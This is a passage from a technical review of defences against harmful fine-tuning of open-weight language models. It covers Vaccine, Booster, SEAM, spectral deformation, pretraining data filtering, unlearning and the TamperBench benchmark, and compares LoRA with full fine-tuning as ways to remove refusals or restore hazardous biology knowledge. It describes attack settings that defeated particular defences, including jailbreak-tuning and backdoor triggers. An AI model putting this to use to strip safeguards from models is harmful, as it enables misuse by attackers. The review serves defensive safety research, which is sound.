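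Defending against LoRA is also difficult because most ordinary users customise open-weight models with it. Tamirisa's team showed that people could still fine-tune the biology version on economics. Its economics accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But they ran this test at the same low learning rate at which full-parameter attacks with hazardous text restored about 60%. Attackers can therefore use the same low-learning-rate fine-tuning that TAR leaves open to ordinary users. A version that blocked LoRA attacks would have to distinguish attackers from ordinary users by what they teach the model.

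## Vaccine, Booster and spectral deformation: which updates they were tested on

TAR's developers trained it only against full-parameter attacks, and LoRA broke it. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built two other defences, Vaccine and Booster, using LoRA and also attacked them with LoRA, so its results don't show how well either would hold up against full fine-tuning.

Both defences modify refusal training. The developer applies them once, before anyone else fine-tunes the model, and any protection they give is in the weights.

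### Vaccine: resisting shifts in the embeddings

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on a mix of ordinary and harmful examples. They compared the model's hidden embeddings (the numbers each attention layer outputs) on the same refusal examples before and after fine-tuning. The more harmful data the mix contained, the further the embeddings moved. They call this *harmful embedding drift* and suspect that it causes the model to stop refusing, because the shifted embeddings may no longer carry the right information about the prompt.

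Vaccine therefore trains the model to keep refusing when its embeddings shift. Its objective is

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of (1/N) Σ L(w, ε; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here w is the model's weights, xᵢ is a harmful prompt, yᵢ is a safe answer to it, and L is the model's error in predicting that answer. ε is a set of shifts, one added to the output of each layer. The inner maximisation finds the shifts, of total size at most ρ, that increase L the most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses under those shifts.

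Finding the exact worst shift would be expensive, so Vaccine treats the loss as a straight line near the current embeddings. The worst shift for layer l is then

ε_l = ρ · g_l / ‖g‖

where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's embedding and g is all these gradients together. Each training step needs two passes through the model, one to compute the shift and one to update the weights with the shift in place. This doubled the time per step for Llama 2 7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds.

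The tests simulate a customer who uploads 1,000 examples of a sentiment-classification task, some of them secretly harmful. The fine-tuned model then responded to 500 new harmful instructions, and an automatic moderation model counted the unsafe answers. With 5% harmful data, 42.8% of answers were unsafe with Vaccine, compared with 52.6% with ordinary refusal training. With 20% harmful data, the difference shrank to 3.4 points (56.6% compared with 60.0%). Vaccine lowered accuracy on the customer's task by about one point.

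In these tests, the model gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of the instructions even before the customer's fine-tuning, so Vaccine had little safety to preserve. A larger ρ gave more protection, but the largest value tested lowered accuracy on the customer's task to 89%.

*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) describes a later version, T-Vaccine, which saves memory by shifting the embeddings of selected layers only.

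### Booster: making a harmful step less effective

When an attacker fine-tunes a model on harmful answers, each step lowers the model's loss on such answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, try to make each step lower it by less. Their objective is

min over w of f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

where f is the loss on refusals and h is the loss on harmful answers. The last term is the harmful loss after one simulated attack step of length α (not the same α as in LoRA). The bracket therefore measures how much that step helped the attacker, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises it.

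Like TAR, Booster simulates an attack during training and uses a first-order approximation, but it simulates one step where TAR simulates 64. Booster penalises the fall in harmful loss, whereas TAR aims to keep the attacker's loss high. Booster's penalty can therefore be small even if the model's harmful loss is low from the start. Before the customer's fine-tuning, the Booster model did have a lower harmful loss than the ordinary model, but its loss then fell much more slowly.

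The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 customer examples. The team used more refusal examples than in the Vaccine paper, and the models started out much safer.

| Harmful share of the customer's data | Ordinary refusal training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
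| 15% | 49.3 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.5 |

Booster clearly outperformed Vaccine here, but longer training made it less effective. When the harmful share stayed at 10% and the customer's data grew from 500 to 2,500 examples, Booster's unsafe answers rose from 3.8% to 50.9%. The largest of these runs contained 250 harmful examples, only 50 more than the run in the last row of the table, but it lasted two and a half times as long and produced twice as many unsafe answers.

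Booster's results also depended on the task and its settings. With Booster, only 1.6% of Qwen2 7B's answers were unsafe, compared with 25.5% after ordinary refusal training. But when the customer's data consisted of answers to open-ended questions, Booster lowered Llama 2 7B's unsafe answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%. Making the simulated step five times longer raised unsafe answers from 8.3% to 72.4%, a far higher rate than with no defence.

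### LoRA on both sides

In the Vaccine experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter to teach refusals, merged it into the model, and then trained a second rank-8 adapter on the customer's data. They say they used adapters because their computing resources were limited. In the Booster experiments, they used rank-32 adapters for both the refusal training and the attack. The defences they compared with Vaccine and Booster also used LoRA. Neither the Vaccine paper nor the main experiments in the Booster paper include a full-parameter attack.

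Vaccine may carry over to full fine-tuning, because its objective concerns shifts in the embeddings, whatever change to the weights causes them. If an attacker changes a matrix by ΔW, its output for an input x shifts by ΔWx, whether or not ΔW is low-rank. But the training only prepares the model for shifts up to size ρ, and an attacker can cause larger ones. Full fine-tuning also changes the feed-forward matrices and vocabulary tables, whereas Vaccine's adapters covered only the attention modules. Thinking Machines found attention-only LoRA clearly inferior, so Vaccine may not have been tested against a strong LoRA attack either.

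Booster depends more directly on the update class, because its simulated step follows the gradient of whatever parameters are being trained. Here those were presumably the adapter's parameters, so Booster trained the model to reduce the effect of steps an adapter can take. A full-parameter step uses the whole gradient, most of which a rank-32 adapter cannot follow. Booster might still reduce the effect of such a step, but a test with LoRA can't show that it does.

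Later papers have tried stronger attacks on these defences. The SEAM paper, discussed below, tests Vaccine against full fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) re-implements Booster and T-Vaccine for a common benchmark whose attacks include full fine-tuning.

### Who chooses the training method

The LoRA-only tests make more sense in the setting the Georgia Tech group had in mind. Some AI companies fine-tune models on examples their customers upload, and keep the resulting models on their own servers. The customer controls the examples but has no direct access to the weights. If the company trains only with LoRA, the defence only needs to withstand LoRA.

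With released weights, the attacker makes every one of these choices:

| Choice | Company-run fine-tuning | Released weights | Main Vaccine and Booster tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning or LoRA | Company | Attacker | LoRA |
| Learning rate | Company | Attacker | One low rate |
| Harmful share of the data | Customer, if it passes screening | Attacker | Up to 20% |
| Amount of training | Company can set a limit | Attacker | Mostly 500 to 2,500 examples |

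For the customer's fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues used a learning rate one hundredth of the one they had used for the refusal training. They explain in the Vaccine paper that a higher rate made the harmful data more damaging without improving accuracy on the customer's task. A company can reasonably choose the lower rate for its customers, but an attacker has good reason to choose a higher one.

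They also argue that customers will rarely upload data with a large share of harmful examples, because the company's screening would probably catch it. But nobody screens the data of an attacker who has the weights. Yang and colleagues' attack on Llama 2-Chat used 100 examples, all of them harmful.

After it receives the data, a company can also mix refusal examples into the training, restrict how far the weights move, or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that all these measures require central control over fine-tuning, so a developer who releases the weights can rely only on defences applied before release. Vaccine and Booster are applied at that stage and could be used in an open-weight model. But their original tests measured how they perform when a company has already limited the attack.

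### SEAM: a defence tested against both

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) assumes an open-weight setting, where the attacker has the weights and can adjust the learning rate and optimizer. Its defence, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's other abilities.

SEAM compares two gradients. One, g_a, is the direction that training on harmful answers would follow (with its sign reversed, since training moves against the gradient), and the other, g_b, is the same for harmless answers. SEAM adjusts the weights to make the cosine similarity between them as low as possible:

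L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

An attack step of size η changes the loss on harmless answers by approximately −η(g_a · g_b). If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss rises, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at harmless ones. Two further terms in the objective train the model to refuse harmful prompts and raise its initial loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps.

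The team attacked Llama 2 7B with 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates, repeating each attack with 20 random seeds. These attacks appear to have used full fine-tuning, since the paper lists LoRA as a separate method. The harm score is a classifier's average rating of the answers, and ability is the average score on four general benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Harm, undefended | Harm, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
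|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest learning rate | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| Second | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| Third | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| Fourth | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| Highest | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

Before the attacks, SEAM had lowered the model's ability by less than one point, so unlike TAR, it left the model usable. SEAM was also tested with 20 seeds per attack, a much better check against lucky runs than TAR originally had.

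Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harm score was above 10% and its ability above 30%. No LoRA or full fine-tuning attack produced a model that met both conditions. They place LoRA among the weaker attacks, which fail to restore harmful behaviour, while the stronger ones destroy the model. All the LoRA attacks used rank 8, so the evidence for LoRA is thinner than for full fine-tuning.

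There is some mathematical reason to expect SEAM to work against both full fine-tuning and LoRA. With plain gradient descent, LoRA's first step follows the gradient only along a few random directions. Averaged over those directions, the step's effect on the harmless loss is smaller than in full fine-tuning but has the same sign. If the harmful and harmless gradients oppose each other in the matrices that the adapter covers, LoRA should also start by damaging the model, but more slowly. This argument covers only the first step, and SEAM gives no guarantee about later ones.

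The same experiments tested Vaccine independently. Wang's team trained Vaccine with an adapter, as its developers had, and then attacked it alongside RMU, TAR, RepNoise, T-Vaccine and SEAM. SEAM had the lowest harm scores. Most of the other defences held at the lowest learning rate, but their harm scores rose significantly at higher rates, while the models lost little general ability. This suggests that resistance measured at one low rate, as in the original Vaccine tests, is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

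SEAM's self-destruction did not occur when the attack data was 20% harmful and 80% ordinary instructions. The model kept its abilities, and its harm score reached 9.5%, just under the team's threshold. SEAM still helped a great deal, since the undefended model reached 76.6%. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, later bypassed SEAM's refusals with methods that involve no fine-tuning.

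### Spectral deformation: slowing gradient descent

TAR, Booster and SEAM all train a model against examples of harmful text. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes spectral deformation, or SpecDef, a defence that needs no training and no harmful text. SpecDef changes a few of the model's matrices so that gradient descent becomes slow or unstable.

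Spectral deformation works through the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one weight x as ½cx², where c is the curvature. The gradient is cx, so a step of size η changes x to (1 − ηc)x. If η is larger than 2/c, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. With a curvature of 10,000, η must stay below 0.0002.

A model's loss curves sharply in some directions and is nearly flat in others, but plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all of them. At a learning rate of 0.0002, each step in a direction with a curvature of 1 covers only 0.02% of the remaining distance, so halving that distance takes about 3,500 steps. One very sharp direction can require a learning rate this small, which slows learning in all the others.

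The curvature depends partly on the singular values of the weight matrices (the strengths of the simple patterns that make up each matrix). The largest one, σ₁, is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Rosati's team proved a lower limit on the sharpest curvature of the loss:

σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its largest singular value is the sharpest curvature. B is a weight matrix in the model. A and C come from the data and the rest of the network, and the cosines measure how well the directions of A, B and C line up. If the other terms on the right-hand side stay fixed and above zero, multiplying B's largest singular value by 1,000 raises the limit a thousandfold.

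The team checked the formula on tiny networks whose curvature they could compute exactly. In one of these, with σ₁(B) set to 1,000, the formula's lower bound on the curvature averaged 309, and the measured curvature was 580.

Standard results then connect curvature to training time. The number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the square of the maximum curvature for ordinary gradient descent, and with its square root for the best possible method on simple bowl-shaped losses. At 10,000 times the curvature, the guarantee takes 100 million times as many steps in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. These guarantees cover the hardest losses with that curvature, so a particular attack may need far fewer steps. The theorem proves that the loss becomes sharply curved, but how much this slows a real attack has to be measured in experiments.

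SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a chosen factor and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. Even with a factor of one billion, scores on four general benchmarks moved by no more than one point. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds.

### What the proof and the experiments cover

The curvature theorem concerns the Hessian over all the model's parameters, which applies to full-parameter training. LoRA trains a different set of parameters with its own Hessian, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover LoRA.

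The experiments include both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but on different models. The table compares attacks without SpecDef to attacks with it at a factor of 10,000. A run counts as diverged once the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has doubled.

| Model and attack | Update class | Without SpecDef | With SpecDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, restoring unlearned biology | Full-parameter | Above 60% on WMDP biology in 26 to 120 steps | All runs diverged, at about 20% |
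| gpt-oss-20b | LoRA | Reached the target score of 60% in 193 to 580 steps | All runs diverged |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, restoring erased nudity | LoRA | 311 instances of nudity in the test images | None |

These are strong results for both classes against attackers who don't adapt to the defence. In the same full-parameter tests on biology, every earlier defence tested failed at some learning rate. TAR, for example, rose above 60% at four of the five rates. The comparison did not include Vaccine or Booster. Attacks on SpecDef also failed with optimizers designed to handle sharp curvature. The best of these, Muon, still diverged once the factor reached 100,000.

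But too small a factor can help the attacker. In one LoRA attack on gpt-oss-20b, a factor of 1,000 cut the average time to reach the target from 580 steps to 16, though at least one run also damaged the model. Rosati and colleagues explain that the deformation makes gradients larger, which speeds up training as long as the steps stay stable. A developer would therefore need to choose a factor high enough for both update classes on the model they plan to release. The team didn't attack any one language model with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, so the results don't show whether the two need the same factor.

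The paper also proves that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training, with overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. This applies to a broad class of defences that slow convergence, including SpecDef. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing the defence made the model 4 to 10 times as large, depending on the factor, and raised memory use from 1.63 GB to as much as 9.30 GB.

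Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend such defences for preventing accidents, such as a user removing refusals while fine-tuning for something else. They expect the extra cost to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a government or another well-funded group.

SpecDef slows training on harmless data as much as on harmful data, which is a serious drawback even when the goal is to prevent accidents. A company that sells fine-tuning couldn't use it on the models it fine-tunes for customers. In an open-weight model, it would stop most people from adapting the model to their own work, which is one of the main reasons they download the weights.

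## Restoring missing knowledge: Deep Ignorance, unlearned models and gpt-oss

Training away refusals makes a model willing to answer harmful questions, but its answers are still limited by what it knows. The experiments on ordinary tasks suggest that full fine-tuning's advantage over LoRA should be largest when an attacker has to teach a model a subject that its developer filtered out of its training data, and smallest when unlearning has only hidden the subject.

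### Models that never learned the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering by pretraining language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text, most of it from the web.

To build the filter, they had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the subjects that WMDP's biology questions cover, and kept 6,178 terms after checks. Their strong filter discarded every document containing two or more of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version added a small classifier in the final stage to keep documents that the word list had wrongly flagged, and discarded only 5% there. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation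 needed for training.

The team also had to fix the test, because a model can answer many of WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers removed 405 of the 1,273 questions because three existing models all answered them correctly when shown only the answer options. They also ran a second test that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

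| Pretraining data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The strong filter brought the second biology score down to chance, and neither filter clearly harmed general ability. But the unfiltered model didn't know much biology, so the filters had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out. Llama 3.1 8B scores higher on the same multiple-choice questions, at 64.6%.

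### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien's team attacked the models by training them on 24,453 papers, including sources of the WMDP questions. Few attackers would have data so well matched to the test. The training made two passes through the papers, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, with 16 examples per step. The longest earlier biology attack the team lists ran for 3,000 steps, with one example per step.

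The filtered models resisted this training better than the other safeguards in the comparison. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. The team concludes that filtering withstands more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing safeguards added after pretraining. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Those articles can hardly have taught a model specialised virology, so the circuit-broken model must still have had the knowledge.

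Two of the four attacks on each model used full fine-tuning and two used LoRA, but the paper doesn't report which method recovered more. It plots only the average of the four runs, with a band showing their standard deviation. The averages for the two methods can therefore differ by at most two standard deviations.

Separate figures might not have settled the question anyway. On the multiple-choice test, only 9 percentage points separate the unfiltered model from the weakly filtered one. In the Brazilian healthcare study described earlier, LoRA achieved 84% of full fine-tuning's gain on the larger dataset. If it did the same here, and full fine-tuning closed the whole gap, LoRA would finish about 1.4 points behind. The sampling error of a score near 43% on 868 questions is

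√(0.43 × 0.57 / 868) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

so two runs per class could easily miss such a difference. The paper also gives a single learning rate for all four runs, and since LoRA usually needs a higher one, any LoRA shortfall could have come from poor tuning.

The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. The computing would cost hundreds of dollars, whether that time covers one run or all four. WMDP's datasets and questions, by contrast, cost over $200,000 to create. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data than GPUs, though they note that nobody has measured how data quality affects the result.

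An attacker who already has the right documents may not need to train the model on them. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 further questions, each accompanied by the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered these well, because filtering removes facts from a model but not its ability to use a text in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from answering, but every combination of safeguards failed when the model was fine-tuned and then given the same open-book test.

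Filtering also did little to protect refusals from fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one pretrained without toxic and harmful text, and fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of its documents, but not for general behaviors such as complying with requests.

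### Knowledge that unlearning only hides

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied models that had learned the hazardous biology before unlearning was applied. They used eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions of the model during training with each method. They attacked these 64 models and a published TAR model in 11 ways, including LoRA and full fine-tuning.

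The table shows the best version from each method. The scores before and after the attack are percentages on WMDP biology, where "after" means after the most effective change to the weights or activations. Writing quality is scored out of 10.

| Method | Unlearning trained with LoRA? | Before | After | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 25 | 67 | 1.3 |
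| RMU | No | 26 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | No | 32 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | No | 29 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | Yes | 24 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | Yes | 26 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | No | 28 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | No | 31 | 64 | 7.8 |

Only TAR kept most of the knowledge hidden, but its models could barely write. Every other method lost more than 30 points. The three methods that used LoRA to suppress the knowledge ended between 66% and 71%, and the five that didn't ended at 65% or below. The methods differ in many other ways, so this difference is only weak evidence that a low-rank safeguard is easier to undo.

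A single step of full fine-tuning on 64 examples of harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. As with TAR, recovery from harmless text means that most of these methods had left the knowledge in the weights. Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, but their list of settings includes runs of up to 50.

The team compared how well each attack worked across all 65 models. The results for LoRA and full fine-tuning were less alike than those for prompt attacks and attacks on the model's activations. A model's resistance to one kind of fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to the other. For 64 of the 65 models, the more effective of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack.

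Part of that difference may come from the settings, because the team ran four full fine-tuning attacks and four LoRA attacks with varying data, learning rates and numbers of steps. In the closest pair, both attacks used the same data source, number of examples and number of steps (16), but LoRA's learning rate was five times higher. The shortest LoRA attacks also took 16 steps, so the single-step result has no LoRA counterpart. One LoRA step would probably recover less than one full fine-tuning step at the same learning rate, because LoRA's first step is so small, but that would matter far less after 16 steps.

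Some later unlearning research tests recovery with LoRA alone. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) applies the same LoRA attack to three other models and reports that existing unlearning methods lose their effect within 100 steps on 100 examples. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also uses LoRA for its fine-tuning attacks, for efficiency. LoRA and full fine-tuning behaved very differently in Che and colleagues' tests, so an unlearning method that withstands LoRA could still fail against full fine-tuning.

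Unlearning may be getting harder to reverse. *RepSelect* (2026) reports a method that withstood ten passes of fine-tuning. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence recovered even less of the removed knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning did.

### OpenAI as a well-funded attacker

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The resulting paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, access to specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker can do a lot of further training but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

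The team relied mainly on reinforcement learning. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and solve specialist problems. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The table compares the biology model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

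| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
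| Four outside tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It concluded that gpt-oss also fell below the threshold and would add little to what people could already do with open-weight models. But OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and the other open-weight models would probably have improved with similar training, so the comparison overstates gpt-oss's lead.

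The cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level puzzles, the improvement was within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports in the model card that the trained model scored 3 points below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Removing refusals couldn't help because gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Most of its mistakes were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

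OpenAI does not say in the study whether it used full fine-tuning or LoRA. The choice may not have mattered much, since Thinking Machines found that even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The assumed attacker could also have afforded enough memory for full fine-tuning. By the standard accounting, full fine-tuning of 120 billion weights takes about 1,920 GB, or 24 GPUs with 80 GB each. At $3.33 per GPU-hour, a million dollars would rent them for more than a year.

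It is much less clear whether the training restored any missing knowledge. Tan and colleagues' experiment with random codes showed that reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts that a model never produces, and a model with a browser can look facts up without storing them. OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the biology model's improvement to browsing and to the model no longer refusing requests. They acknowledge that further pretraining, for example on the documents they had filtered out, might have achieved more. Their experiment is therefore a better test of what an attacker could get from the model's existing knowledge and the web than of how quickly an attacker could restore missing knowledge.

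Those gaps may also have been small. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether this mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse, they did about equally well in biology. Halving a dataset probably leaves many documents that state the same facts as the removed ones, whereas O'Brien's team tried to remove every document on the subject.

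METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent and partly addressed the sixth, a call for clear criteria for the "High" threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance but didn't share them. METR also notes that the study's threat model excluded attackers with more resources, such as those who might benefit if a biology company retrained the model extensively and published the new weights. Such retraining could restore far more knowledge than OpenAI's experiment did, and a company that could pay for it could easily use full fine-tuning.

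### Separating the update class from data and computing

The model's existing knowledge makes the largest difference in these experiments. Che and colleagues' single-step attack used at most 33,000 tokens of harmless biology text and recovered much of the suppressed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used about 9,000 times as much text, all of it on the target subject, and the filtered models still resisted. The two teams used different models and tests, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But O'Brien and colleagues' comparison of filtering with circuit breaking supports the same conclusion, and it used the same model architecture and attacks for both.

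Full fine-tuning of a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 110 GB of memory by the standard accounting. Two H200s can easily hold that, so computing power was not the main obstacle at this size, and LoRA would save an attacker little. On a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, LoRA might be the only option for an attacker without 24 GPUs. At either size, the attacker still needs the right text, and LoRA with better data could well work better than full fine-tuning with worse data.

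Neither study of missing knowledge shows whether LoRA is worse than full fine-tuning at restoring it. O'Brien's team averaged the results of the two methods together, and OpenAI didn't say which method it used. Che and colleagues compared the two, but mostly on knowledge that the models still had. The Brazilian study is still the best evidence for the prediction.

The earlier capacity estimate implies that the amount of knowledge an attack restores to a filtered model should depend on LoRA's rank. O'Brien's attack data contained about 150 million distinct tokens, nearly twice what a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3 8B could store but less than half of what a rank-64 adapter could. An attacker who used a low rank might therefore recover less than one who used full fine-tuning, but could remove that limit by raising the rank.

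O'Brien's team released both the filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers could test this. They would train each filtered model on the same text with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at several ranks, choosing the best learning rate separately for each and running several seeds. They would also need a larger set of questions, because 868 may be too few to detect the expected difference. Running the same attacks on an unlearned version of the unfiltered model would show whether full fine-tuning outperforms LoRA specifically at teaching new facts or in general.

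## TamperBench: both kinds of update tried on the same models

TamperBench, a 2026 benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, compares LoRA and full fine-tuning as ways to remove refusals. The team attacked 21 models with both methods, using the same harmful examples for both and tuning each attack separately for each model. On average, the two methods were almost equally effective.

### The models, the attacks and the scoring

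The models belong to the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families and have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Some are base models, which have had only pretraining. Others have also had post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Five are copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct with a defence added, for which TamperBench used the weights released by each defence's developers.

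The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes all 21 as leading open-weight models. This is an overstatement, because far larger open-weight models exist and the five defended copies are research prototypes.

Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Six of these use 1,350 harmful examples. The other two imitate a user who weakens refusals by accident, and use harmless passages from books. The ninth, an embedding attack, adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt until the model complies, without changing the weights.

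After each attack, the model answers a set of harmful requests, and GPT-4o-mini rates the answers using the StrongREJECT rubric. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is. Unlike a refusal rate, this score is low when the model complies but its answer contains nothing useful.

The team also checks that the model is still competent, using 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. An attack counts only if the model loses no more than 10% of its original score, so a model that starts at 45% must finish at 40.5% or higher. For each pair of model and attack, the benchmark reports

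max over c of S(c), subject to U(c) ≥ 0.9 · U₀

where c is one configuration of the attack, S(c) is the StrongREJECT score it produces, U(c) is the MMLU-Pro score afterwards and U₀ is the MMLU-Pro score before.

### Why each attack gets its own search

Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same settings is unfair. LoRA usually needs a much higher learning rate, so any shared rate will suit one method better than the other, and the results will partly depend on which method the tester's chosen rate favours. This problem also affected the original TAR tests.

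TamperBench instead runs 40 trials for each pair of model and fine-tuning attack. Search software chooses each trial's settings based on earlier results. It can vary the learning rate, the number of steps, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. The learning rate can vary over a thousandfold range, which is wide enough to include good values for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Eight fine-tuning attacks on 21 models come to 6,720 training runs.

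The benchmark reports the best of the 40 trials and not their average, which matches what a real attacker would keep.

The search still covers LoRA's options more thinly than full fine-tuning's. Each method gets 40 trials, but leaving aside the learning rate, full fine-tuning has 36 possible combinations of settings, while LoRA has 144 because it also has four possible ranks. This probably makes little difference to LoRA's results, since O'Neill's team found that rank hardly mattered with 5,000 training examples.

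The results could also be biased in the other direction. The software searches for the highest StrongREJECT score, and the team applies the MMLU-Pro limit only afterwards. If full fine-tuning damages models more often, more of its 40 trials will break the limit, leaving fewer to choose from. A search that used both scores from the start might find better full-parameter attacks.

### A gap of 0.01

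The table gives the mean StrongREJECT score across all 21 models for the six attacks that train on harmful examples.

| Attack | Update class | Training examples | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | LoRA | Harmful, with wording that gives the model a reason to comply | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Full-parameter | Harmful | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | LoRA | Harmful | 0.81 |
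| Backdoor | LoRA | Harmful, with a fixed trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Multilingual | Full-parameter | Harmful, translated into French | 0.76 |
| Style modulation | LoRA | Harmful, with neutral framing | 0.76 |

The two rows for ordinary harmful fine-tuning are the direct comparison, because both attacks use the same examples and differ only in which parameters they train. The difference of 0.01 is too small to show that either method is better. It fits the earlier prediction that LoRA should nearly match full fine-tuning when the attacker only wants to remove refusals.

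The strongest attack on average, competing objectives, is a form of *jailbreak-tuning*, which teaches a model to respond to a jailbreak prompt. It gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Since it uses LoRA, testing a defence only against full-parameter training would have missed this attack. But its lead doesn't show that LoRA is the stronger method. The team didn't run a full-parameter version with the same prompt wording, so the wording may account for the whole difference.

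Changing the training examples affected the score more than switching between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Translating the examples into French lowered the full fine-tuning score by 0.06. The four LoRA attacks differ only in the wording of their prompts and answers, yet their scores span a range of 0.08.

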